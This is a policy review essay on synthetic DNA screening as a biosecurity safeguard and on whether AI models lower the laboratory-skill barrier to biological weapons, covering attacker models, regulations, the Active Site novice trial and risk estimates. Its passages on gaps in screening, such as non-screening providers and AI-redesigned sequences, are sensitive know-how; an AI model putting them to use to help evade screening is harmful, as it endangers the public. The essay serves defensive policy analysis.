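The strategy treats screening as a stopgap until vaccines and other defences are ready. IFP expects these to take years to develop and distribute, even with help from AI. The COVID-19 vaccine rollout was the fastest in history, yet low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. Meanwhile, AI may enable many more people to do advanced biological work.

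The authors' review of more than 200 alternatives took several months. They give three reasons for preferring synthetic DNA:

  1. Engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA. Many other inputs matter only for a narrow class of threats. If governments restricted a specialised laboratory animal, for example, an attacker could choose a pathogen that did not require it.
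  2. A DNA order reveals more about a buyer's intentions than an order for pipettes does, because it includes the sequence. This may show whether the customer wants part of a dangerous pathogen or a harmless gene.
  3. Gene-length DNA is hard to make well, so few companies sell it. Amateur biologists already make their own versions of some common laboratory supplies, but they cannot easily do the same with gene-length DNA. China has 33% of the providers, the United States 25% and the European Union 11%.

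*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) recounts that an American advisory board recommended in 2006 that the government focus on the moment when a company fills a customer's DNA order, because this turns a digital sequence into physical material. Better design software does not remove that step. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone still has to make and test an AI-generated design to find out whether it works.

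The claim that attackers need synthetic DNA applies only to engineered pathogens, not to the natural organisms that governments used in earlier weapons, so it is narrower than the word "chokepoint" suggests. IFP knows of no case in which someone used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so the evidence that attackers would need it comes from analysing how they might proceed.

### Conditions for success

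The authors set four conditions for 2030:

  - Coverage: more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or desktop synthesis machines screen both orders and customers.
  - Strategic ambiguity: an attacker cannot easily tell which companies might let a dangerous order through.
  - Access: DNA remains cheap and easy to obtain for legitimate customers.
  - Effectiveness: 90% of providers correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

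Access depends mostly on the cost of checking customers. Companies can already check sequences with free software, but someone has to look up each customer's publications and employer and check for sanctions. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of this work from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as human reviewers. A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so checking the customer with AI assistance would add less than 2% to the price, compared with as much as 20% without it.

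DNA synthesis companies have little incentive to screen orders, even when screening is cheap. The public receives nearly all the benefit, and investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker without good records. IFP concludes that voluntary screening will not spread far enough. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have screened orders voluntarily for more than a decade, but IFP says that tests of the industry, most of them unpublished, have found screening inadequate overall.

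Sentinel Bio's coverage target is more demanding than it may look because it counts companies rather than production capacity. This matters because an attacker can buy from a small company. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* reports that in 2017 the consortium estimated that its members had 80% of commercial gene synthesis capacity. But if 10 large companies made 80% of the world's synthetic genes and 190 small ones made the rest, screening by only the large companies would cover 80% of production but 5% of providers.

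### A model of repeated attempts

In 2025 the authors worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to estimate how much protection different levels of screening would give. They used a Markov chain, a model in which someone moves between a fixed set of situations and the probability of each move depends only on the current situation. The attacker goes through these stages:

  1. Before placing an order, the attacker may give up or law enforcement may intervene.
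  2. The attacker chooses a provider, and obtains the DNA if that provider does not screen or if its screening fails. The attacker may have identified a provider that does not screen or may have picked one by luck.
  3. A provider that catches the order refuses it and may report the attacker.
  4. An attacker who is still free and willing can try again.

According to IFP, patchy screening provides almost no protection in this model, and raising coverage from 10% to 20% makes little difference. Protection improves rapidly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP chose 80% as an ambitious target and says that it is not a threshold.

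A simplified version with invented numbers shows why the gains come late. Suppose every attacker places an order with a randomly chosen provider. Screening catches 90% of dangerous orders, and after each refusal there is a 50% chance that the attacker is arrested or gives up.

| Providers that screen | Attacker's chance of eventually obtaining the DNA |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
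| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

When few companies screen, most attackers succeed on the first try, and those who are refused will probably succeed on the next. When most companies screen, a second attempt will probably be refused too, with another chance of arrest. Raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers the attacker's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and going from 80% to 90% lowers it by 12. Sentinel Bio also varied deterrence and the chance of arrest, which may help explain why its own curve bends more sharply.

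High coverage is not enough if another condition fails. With 80% of providers screening, the same example gives these results:

| Change to the example | Attacker's chance of eventually obtaining the DNA |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Half of attackers know a provider that does not screen | 72% |
| Screening catches only 50% of dangerous orders | 75% |
| Each refusal has only a 10% chance of ending the attempt | 80% |

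IFP reaches the same conclusion about ambiguity, coverage and effectiveness, and finds that a serious failure in any of them lets the attacker through. Its essay describes the model's stages but doesn't give the probabilities, though the model is available on request. The curve's general shape is easy to defend because it follows from letting attackers try again. Where the curve bends depends on numbers that nobody can measure well, such as how many people a refusal would discourage.

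The published curve also covers only gene-length DNA bought by mail order. According to the paper, the same model would work for other sources, but protecting one source does not protect the rest. If the attacker in the example had a 60% chance through some other source, 80% coverage would lower the attacker's best chance only to 60%.

### What attackers know

IFP compares strategic ambiguity with LoJack, the hidden car tracker, though IFP's 80% target is far above the share of cars that had one. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, are less confident about partial coverage. They argue that attackers can look for places with weaker rules, so the least strict providers limit everyone else's protection. IFP thinks this view gives too much weight to whether a company blocks an order, because screening can also deter people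 from ordering and produce reports that lead the police to them. Zakaria and colleagues agree that deterrence grows disproportionately as more companies take part. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an attacker can find out where the gaps are.

The available figures do not settle this. Zakaria and colleagues report that 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening. Real coverage could be much higher, because a company can screen without advertising it, and IFP would prefer companies to stay off public lists. The 700 also include many companies outside the market of about 200 that IFP describes. But researchers interviewed in 15 African countries said the providers they used did little or no screening. Customers notice whether a supplier asks questions, so where almost none do, it may be hard to keep people unsure which suppliers screen.

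IFP says that researchers kept several tests of the industry unpublished, partly to avoid showing attackers which companies were weak. This secrecy also leaves honest customers without some of the information they need to choose a careful supplier. Confidential audits could give regulators that information, but the public would have to trust the auditors.

A national mandate fits the strategy better than a list of volunteers because it forces an attacker to assume that any company in the country may screen. By IFP's market shares, mandates in the United States and the European Union would cover 36% of gene-length providers, and adding China would raise that to 69%. In the simplified model, the attacker's chance of success would be 81% with the first two mandates and 55% with all three. Even with full compliance, the three mandates would fall short of the 80% target unless companies elsewhere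 also screened.

China has no national screening policy, according to Mehta and Hopkins, though large Chinese providers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. There is no binding global standard either. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* warns that the scrutiny an order receives may depend more on the provider and the country than on the order's risk.

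### Live pathogens, desktop machines and new designs

Live pathogens are the main challenge to the claim that attackers need synthetic DNA, because someone who already has a dangerous organism does not have to build its genome. IFP accepts this and calls live pathogens a "comparably important chokepoint". It proposes controls on the collections that store them, and on the contract research companies and automated laboratories that could work with them. The plan is sensible, but adopting it means giving up the idea that every pathway includes the same step.

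Desktop synthesis machines raise a different problem because they let users make DNA without ordering it. The machines have existed since the 1980s, but the Arms Control Association says recent advances have made them considerably more capable. Its proposals would move the check from the order to the machine. It wants governments to certify the machines, check their buyers, track resales and require secure records of what users make.

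IFP replies that few of the machines are in use today and that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on a machine with no internet connection. Building screening in now would cost manufacturers much less than adding it to thousands of machines later. The argument depends on someone doing the work soon, but IFP could not find anyone working full-time on securing these machines.

Critics also doubt that screeners can keep recognising dangerous orders. Many checks compare an order with sequences from listed organisms and toxins. CSIS counted 63 entries on the main American list in 2025, and about 150 with export controls included, and argued that fixed lists would miss a harmful design that resembled nothing on them. Researchers have since shown that genome design is practical in at least one harmless case. According to IFP, they used an AI model to design working viruses that infect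 bacteria, some different enough from known viruses to count as new species.

Better lists would help with known threats, but not with ones nobody has identified yet. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of companies, officials and scientists, has already classified more than 1.1 million sequences by risk. Regulators could adopt this classification, which is far more detailed than a list of organisms.

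AI can also redesign a known protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* describes tests of screening tools on such redesigned sequences. Some tools could not reliably detect them, and the researchers worked with companies and other specialists to build patches. Wittmann and colleagues published the findings in *Science* in 2025, after developers had begun to update their tools. Zakaria and colleagues report that performance still varied among the updated tools in later tests.

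IFP gives two reasons for not treating this as the most urgent problem. First, laboratory tests on a few harmless proteins found that redesigned versions did not reliably keep their function, so a sequence that passes screening may be useless to an attacker. Second, better screening software achieves little while many companies do not screen at all. The first reason is weaker because the tests covered few proteins and used design tools from about 2023. IFP expects the protection from this loss of function to shrink as AI improves.

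A longer-term answer is to screen sequences by what they would do instead of what they resemble. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is feasible because only a small fraction of possible protein sequences work, and a model can learn the physical and chemical constraints on which ones do. The paper suggests starting with toxins, which are easier to assess than the many functions that make a pathogen dangerous. Sentinel Bio is optimistic about this approach but not entirely disinterested, because it has funded a company that develops this kind of screening.

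### The American policy of November 2026

The United States had tied screening to research funding before. Under the White House science office's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding were to buy only from companies that followed its rules. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and they missed the deadline by 15 months.

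The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, explains the new policy's requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and desktop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, send orders through an approved screener, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New desktop machines must not run any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

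The biggest change is in who oversees screening. The CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards, approve screeners and test how well screeners and suppliers perform. Screeners will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. These changes bear on two of the weak points in Sentinel Bio's model, because testing should improve detection and reporting should make it riskier for an attacker to try again.

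A university that violates the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The government can hold the whole institution responsible for one researcher's purchase. The rules take full effect in October 2027.

But they bind only people who take federal funding. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from uncertified suppliers. Some suppliers will probably screen everyone, since one system for all customers may be simpler to run, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to combine two existing bills into a law that covers every supplier. It also notes that a future president could change the policy, and that NIST's work depends on funding.

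Scientists gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University regards the move from voluntary to verified screening as real progress, but worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder, though he finds some of its key wording vague. He hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers.

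Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is more concerned about what the policy leaves out. It applies only in the United States, and scientists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. The rules for desktop machines cover new ones, but owners of existing machines do not have to trade them in. Gronvall considers screening necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic.

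Under the policy, the health department will publish a list of certified suppliers, according to the CITI Program. Universities need the list to know where they may buy, but publishing it conflicts with Sentinel Bio's strategy. IFP had warned in June that naming the companies that screen also helps an attacker guess which ones do not. Some uncertainty will remain, because a company missing from the list may still screen. The law that NTI proposes would reduce the conflict by requiring every supplier in the American market to screen, whether or not it appeared on a list.

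Such a law has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed in June alongside scientists, security specialists and DNA manufacturers. AI companies have reason to fear misuse, but they also have an interest in making DNA synthesis the chokepoint. The Congressional Research Service notes that the November policy gives duties to DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily to AI developers.

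### Rules in other countries

Other governments have chosen different ways to enforce screening. The table's entries for measures outside the United States draw on Mehta and Hopkins and on Zakaria and colleagues.

| | Measure | Who must comply | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want their business | Loss of funding |
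| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU | Audits, and fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue |
| United Kingdom | Guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None comparable |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Providers, under detailed rules that a regulator would write | Offences for non-compliance |

The European proposal would go furthest because it would apply no matter who pays for the research. It would also require desktop machines to include screening. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. New Zealand's bill has stalled in a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms, which have little to do with screening.

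The British guidance is voluntary but detailed. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that the guidance asks providers to verify the customer's identity for every order and to have customers update their information every 18 months. For some sequences, customers should also prove that they have legal permission to hold them. The British government named mandatory screening as a priority in 2025, so the guidance may become the basis for binding rules.

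American rules can influence companies abroad without a treaty. Buyers in the United States make about 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, but Mehta and Hopkins estimate that screening requirements there could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want access to the market. IFP spoke to a German provider that had adopted better screening software so that its customers could qualify for American grants. This influence is strongest on exporters. A small provider with only local customers can ignore it, but still counts in full towards Sentinel Bio's coverage target.

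### Sentinel Bio revises its strategy

On 6 November, the day after the White House released its policy, Sentinel Bio updated the June strategy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the policy as a big step towards their goals. They also wrote that technical advances over the previous six months had made screening of gene-length DNA "insufficient as a standalone safeguard". These included advances in laboratory methods and in AI agents, whose abilities mean that many current screening procedures may need further patches.

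The change is smaller than it sounds, because the June essay had already argued for controls at other steps and warned that screening only whole genes would become harder to defend. Monrad and colleagues still call synthetic DNA an outstanding chokepoint, and they plan to secure desktop machines, extend screening to more products and improve detection of AI-assisted designs. The new American policy addresses part of their concern because it covers more than gene-length DNA.

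The speed with which the warning came true is new. Five months passed between the strategy and its revision, while the American rules will need another eleven months to take full effect and the European ones may take longer. If a government writes a single technical definition of a dangerous order into law, that definition could be out of date before the first inspection. The American policy calls for a review at least every four years, which looks slow by comparison, though NIST may be able to update its standards more often.

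Monrad and colleagues have long championed screening, but they say they would give it a lower priority if it became less robust than they had hoped. Few advocates of a single safeguard say so plainly that they might abandon it. They do not say what evidence would persuade them, which would be useful to know before governments and companies spend years building screening systems.

For now, Sentinel Bio is adding to its plan, with Schmitt starting a programme on other physical chokepoints. It will begin with contract research companies, automated laboratories and materials such as live pathogens, which were among the steps the June review ranked below or level with DNA. Some will be harder to police than DNA, since a research contract can cover many kinds of work and is not a sequence that software can check.

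The organisation also wants better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement. In the simplified model with 80% coverage, raising the chance that a refusal ends an attempt from 10% to 50% lowers the attacker's chance of success from 80% to 44%, even if no more companies start screening. Reports from several kinds of supplier could help further, because an order that looks harmless to a DNA company may look suspicious to an investigator who also knows what the customer asked a laboratory to do.

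## Laboratory skill as a barrier to biological weapons

Apart from screening, many experts are reassured by the fact that few people have the practical skill to make a biological weapon. They argue that AI models supply text, and that text does not teach anyone to work in a laboratory. The argument depends on this skill being tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

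### The case for reassurance

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues that past biological weapons programmes struggled less with access to technology than with building up expertise, adapting methods to local conditions and fitting the stages of the work together. She contrasts this history with the expectation, repeated since the 1980s, that each new technology, from DNA synthesis to gene editing, would put biological weapons within reach of untrained people.

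In her account, tacit knowledge exists in individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals have skills they may not know they are using, and a colleague can learn these only by working beside them for a long time. A team knows things together that no member knows alone, and it tends to lose that knowledge when it splits up. An organisation's habits can make it easier or harder for people to learn from one another. A chatbot that gives perfect instructions supplies none of this, and a novice may be unable to tell whether the instructions are right.

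Turning a pathogen into a weapon also involves later stages that need different expertise, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley therefore criticises assessments that look only at whether AI could help someone design or make an agent. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) likewise asked researchers to analyse the whole chain from intention to harm. It judged that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, but its evidence came from models of 2023 and 2024, so that judgement is out of date.

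Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI interviewed biosecurity professionals for the newsletter Second Thoughts. In *Tacit Knowledge*, she compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under someone experienced. Someone working alone may take weeks to understand why an experiment failed. One reader with laboratory experience replied that this was a slight exaggeration and that most of the techniques need only basic coordination and first-year college science. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

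Revill and Jefferson argue that neglecting tacit knowledge distorts perceptions of the threat, but also that information and communications technology has already eroded parts of it.

### Soviet factories and a Japanese cult

The Soviet Union ran the largest and longest biological weapons programme, which cost an estimated $35 billion over about sixty years. Its scientists designed two weapons at one Russian institute and sent samples and extensive written instructions to factories elsewhere. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the factories could not make either weapon until the designers came to help. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, producing one of the weapons took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge, but adapting the process to the site took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original.

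This is good evidence that documents alone were not enough, even for trained staff with state support. It is weaker evidence about terrorists, because the Soviet factories had to meet military requirements on an industrial scale. A small group would have fewer resources, but it might settle for a much cruder weapon.

Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a wealthy group whose specialists lacked experience of the particular work needed to make biological weapons. Olvera puts the cult's wealth at an estimated $1 billion and notes that its members included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It spent about six years and perhaps $10 million on biological weapons, but when members sprayed what they believed was a deadly agent from a rooftop, they harmed nobody.

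The skill barrier kept Aum Shinrikyo from making an effective biological weapon, but the cult turned to nerve agent and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The barrier may still have saved many lives, because a chemical does not spread from person to person as some pathogens do. Whether the barrier succeeded depends on whether the harm to be prevented is a pandemic or mass murder.

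One failed programme also cannot show how the next would go. Olvera's critical reader called the programme a case of "freakish incompetence" that might not happen again.

### How much can people write down?

The most direct challenge comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025), who argue in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that analysts should stop presuming that tacit knowledge protects us. They argue that what people call tacit knowledge consists of many separate capabilities, such as choosing between methods or troubleshooting, and that a model can put much of the necessary guidance into words. They questioned three 2024 models about a virology test case and judged the models' instructions accurate.

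Brent and McKelvey's historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who built a bomb in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) recounts that he had no real scientific training, learned from online sources and kept solving problems his instructions had not covered. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

Breivik's case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes master difficult technical work, but not how often amateurs succeed, since those who gave up left fewer records. He was also working with chemicals. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that living organisms are sensitive to handling and surroundings, so the same instructions can give different results in different places.

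The dialogues with AI models show that a model could describe the work, but not that a novice could follow the description. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would add that Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge too narrowly. If it means only tips that nobody has bothered to write down, a model can learn them. Manual skills and skills shared across a team are harder to put into writing.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, offer a way through some of this. They and their co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and they arrange skills by how long people take to learn them:

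| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

The skills in the top three rows are widespread. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and thousands of students enter an international competition in engineering biology each year. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but say that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's examples come mostly from the bottom two rows. The two sides therefore disagree more about which skills an attacker would need than about how people learn, and they would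 struggle to settle this disagreement in public without describing the attack.

### The trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the Active Site trial, which tested whether AI helps novices with ordinary laboratory work. The trial ran in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. They worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions, and the scientists who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

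The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and, near the end, GPT-5. The researchers used versions without the safety filters that might have blocked answers. These were the strongest models on sale at the time, but they are well behind those of late 2026.

Participants attempted five tasks. Three of them formed the core of a process for making a virus, which the researchers modelled with a harmless one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

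| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed all the core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

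Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect is therefore unlikely for the AI models and users they tested, but a modest one is plausible.

The often-quoted finding that the AI group did better on 16 of 17 measures refers to steps within the tasks, not to whole tasks. The full paper divides the work into smaller steps and reports that the AI group did better on 21 of 22. In both counts, the results are not independent, because a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives no further help.

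### Why the parts can improve without the whole

Small gains on individual tasks are easy to miss when the outcome measured is completing all of them. The largest gain was in growing cells, where the success rate rose by about a quarter, from 55% to 69%. If nothing else had changed, the share of novices completing all the core tasks would also have risen by about a quarter, from five people in 76 to about six. One extra person is too small a difference to detect reliably in a trial of this size. Help with the hardest tasks would have mattered more, but the AI group did slightly worse at DNA assembly.

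Luck could also have hidden a real effect. If two more people in the AI group had finished, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's. But most of the gains on individual tasks were small enough to be due to chance.

One result counts against the idea that a lack of manual skill caused the low success rates. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on skills that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the novices managed it without AI. People can therefore sometimes learn a skill alone even when it is hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video can demonstrate a technique better than text can.

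DNA assembly, by contrast, began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the conversations and notebooks for a study by SecureBio and RAND. They followed the 77 people with AI access through the task:

| Stage | People remaining |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
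| Used the right components in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly because their requests included the right components among others. On the new count, about half of those who requested materials began their last attempt with a plan that could not have worked, and the models had often given them bad advice. Among those with a workable plan, 41% succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12, or 32% of the group. That estimate is probably too high, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work.

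This finding makes the trial less reassuring. Some of what looked like a lack of skill was the result of incorrect text, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the damaging mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. In November, they still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as yet to be done. Until someone publishes one, the best evidence on novices doing laboratory work concerns models that are more than a year old.

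Better models might not close the whole gap. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of reasoning about real laboratory procedures, found that models did comparatively poorly on questions that required tacit knowledge or a sense of what an expert would try first.

### From the trial to an actual attack

Participants had advantages that an attacker might lack. They did not have to work in secret, and the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Completing the core tasks did not show that a participant could run a whole project, let alone produce a weapon.

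In other ways the conditions were harder than an attacker's. Participants had only eight weeks, while an attacker might spend years on the work, and they could not study at home or ask an expert. Their commitment also varied, and 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions.

Another limitation is that a trial of ordinary students estimates how much AI helps the average novice, whereas the danger comes from the rare person who is both capable and determined. Nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks, five of them without AI. That share is small, but it is not negligible when millions of people have science degrees.

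### What benchmarks measure

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive, so AI companies rely mostly on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or computer tasks. Benchmark results can look alarming. For example, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. However, o3 was also one of the models used in the Active Site trial.

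AI models also help people far more with computer work than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on computer-based biology tasks. The participants answered questions or wrote programs, so they were done once they had a good answer, whereas people in the laboratory still had to carry out the physical work.

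A benchmark can fail to track real ability in other ways. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that a model can solve some tasks about biological sequences from simple statistical features, such as length, without understanding the biology. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without improving the ability it is meant to measure. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used a method from educational testing and found that many questions no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. But recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real risks, so it would be wrong to dismiss rising scores as better test-taking.

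Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of hundreds of papers on what AI biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A score describes what a model can do under test conditions. Risk also depends on who uses the model, what else they need, and whether they want to cause harm. A high score therefore leaves much more uncertainty about risk than a low one. A low score for a carefully tested model is fairly reassuring, because a model that cannot explain the laboratory work is unlikely to teach it.

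The boundary between computer work and laboratory work is also moving. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could begin to operate specialised biological software, which may lower the expertise its users need. Even the most sceptical experts Olvera interviewed expected AI-guided laboratory robots to eventually make bench skills easier to transfer. Most of today's automated laboratories, however, are built for particular projects, and experts have to reconfigure them for each new kind of work.

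### Turning test results into estimates of risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to bridge the gap between tests and risk. His report for GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI policy, considers one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

  1. The number of people at each level of training.
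  2. The share who could make such a virus in a laboratory.
  3. The share whom someone would catch or stop.
  4. The share who would try in a given year.
  5. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
  6. The number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then supposes that AI crosses two thresholds. A randomised trial finds that it enables an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a complex virus, and expert judges find that it helps produce satisfactory attack plans. With no new safeguards, his estimates change as follows:

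| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs able to make a virus | 20% of 150,000 | 40% of 150,000 |
| Science graduates able to make a virus | 1% of 20 million | 11% of 20 million |
| Others able to make a virus | 0.1% of 200 million | 1% of 200 million |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 13% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

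In the model, when AI crosses the thresholds, the number of capable PhDs rises from about 30,000 to 60,000, and the number of capable science graduates rises from about 200,000 to 2.2 million. Modest help for a large group can therefore matter more than substantial help for a small one, which is a good reason to test novices even though each expert is more dangerous.

The Active Site trial cannot rule out the first threshold on its own. At the top of its confidence interval, AI would raise success on the core tasks from about 7% to 17%, or roughly ten percentage points. The best estimate was no gain, and the trial used a simpler virus than the threshold requires. But the trial was so small that its finding of "no significant difference" is consistent with an effect that Righetti would consider serious.

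Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's estimates. Their median estimate was that the yearly chance would rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because they used the same sparse evidence and his framework. The ranges are wide enough to support very different policies. Righetti sees the model as a way to find where experts disagree, and has put it online so that people can enter their own assumptions.

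### Motive, organisation or skill

One of those assumptions concerns motive. Righetti estimates that, before AI crosses the thresholds, 89,000 people could engineer a virus without being caught or stopped. He also estimates that only about 0.3 per million capable PhDs would try in any year, and that the rate is lower in the other groups. If those figures are roughly right, the lack of attacks is due at least as much to a lack of motive as to a lack of skill.

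Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, explains why so few people attempt biological attacks. An attacker cannot aim a pathogen or decide when it will take effect, and it may harm the attacker's own side. Bombs, guns and chemical weapons are cheaper and more predictable. Breivik, for example, killed eight people with a bomb and then shot 69. AI can also make other weapons easier to use, so it need not make biological ones more attractive by comparison. But this reasoning assumes that attackers have limited aims. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may see uncontrolled spread as an advantage.

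Motive and skill are not independent. In Righetti's scenario, AI makes more graduates capable and also makes capable graduates twice as likely to try. People may not seriously consider a plan until it seems possible.

The evidence on skill is no stronger than the evidence on motive. Two experts Olvera consulted estimated how many Americans have the skills and access to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number in universities at 6,000 to 10,000, while the biotechnologist Michael Montague put it at 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using a laboratory at night. Whether colleagues would notice is a question of organisation, and it matters because a skilled person who cannot work unobserved for long enough poses little threat.

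The need for laboratory skill gives little protection against insiders, who have learned it at work and do not need AI to supply it. By Olvera's count, the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s was the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory was responsible.

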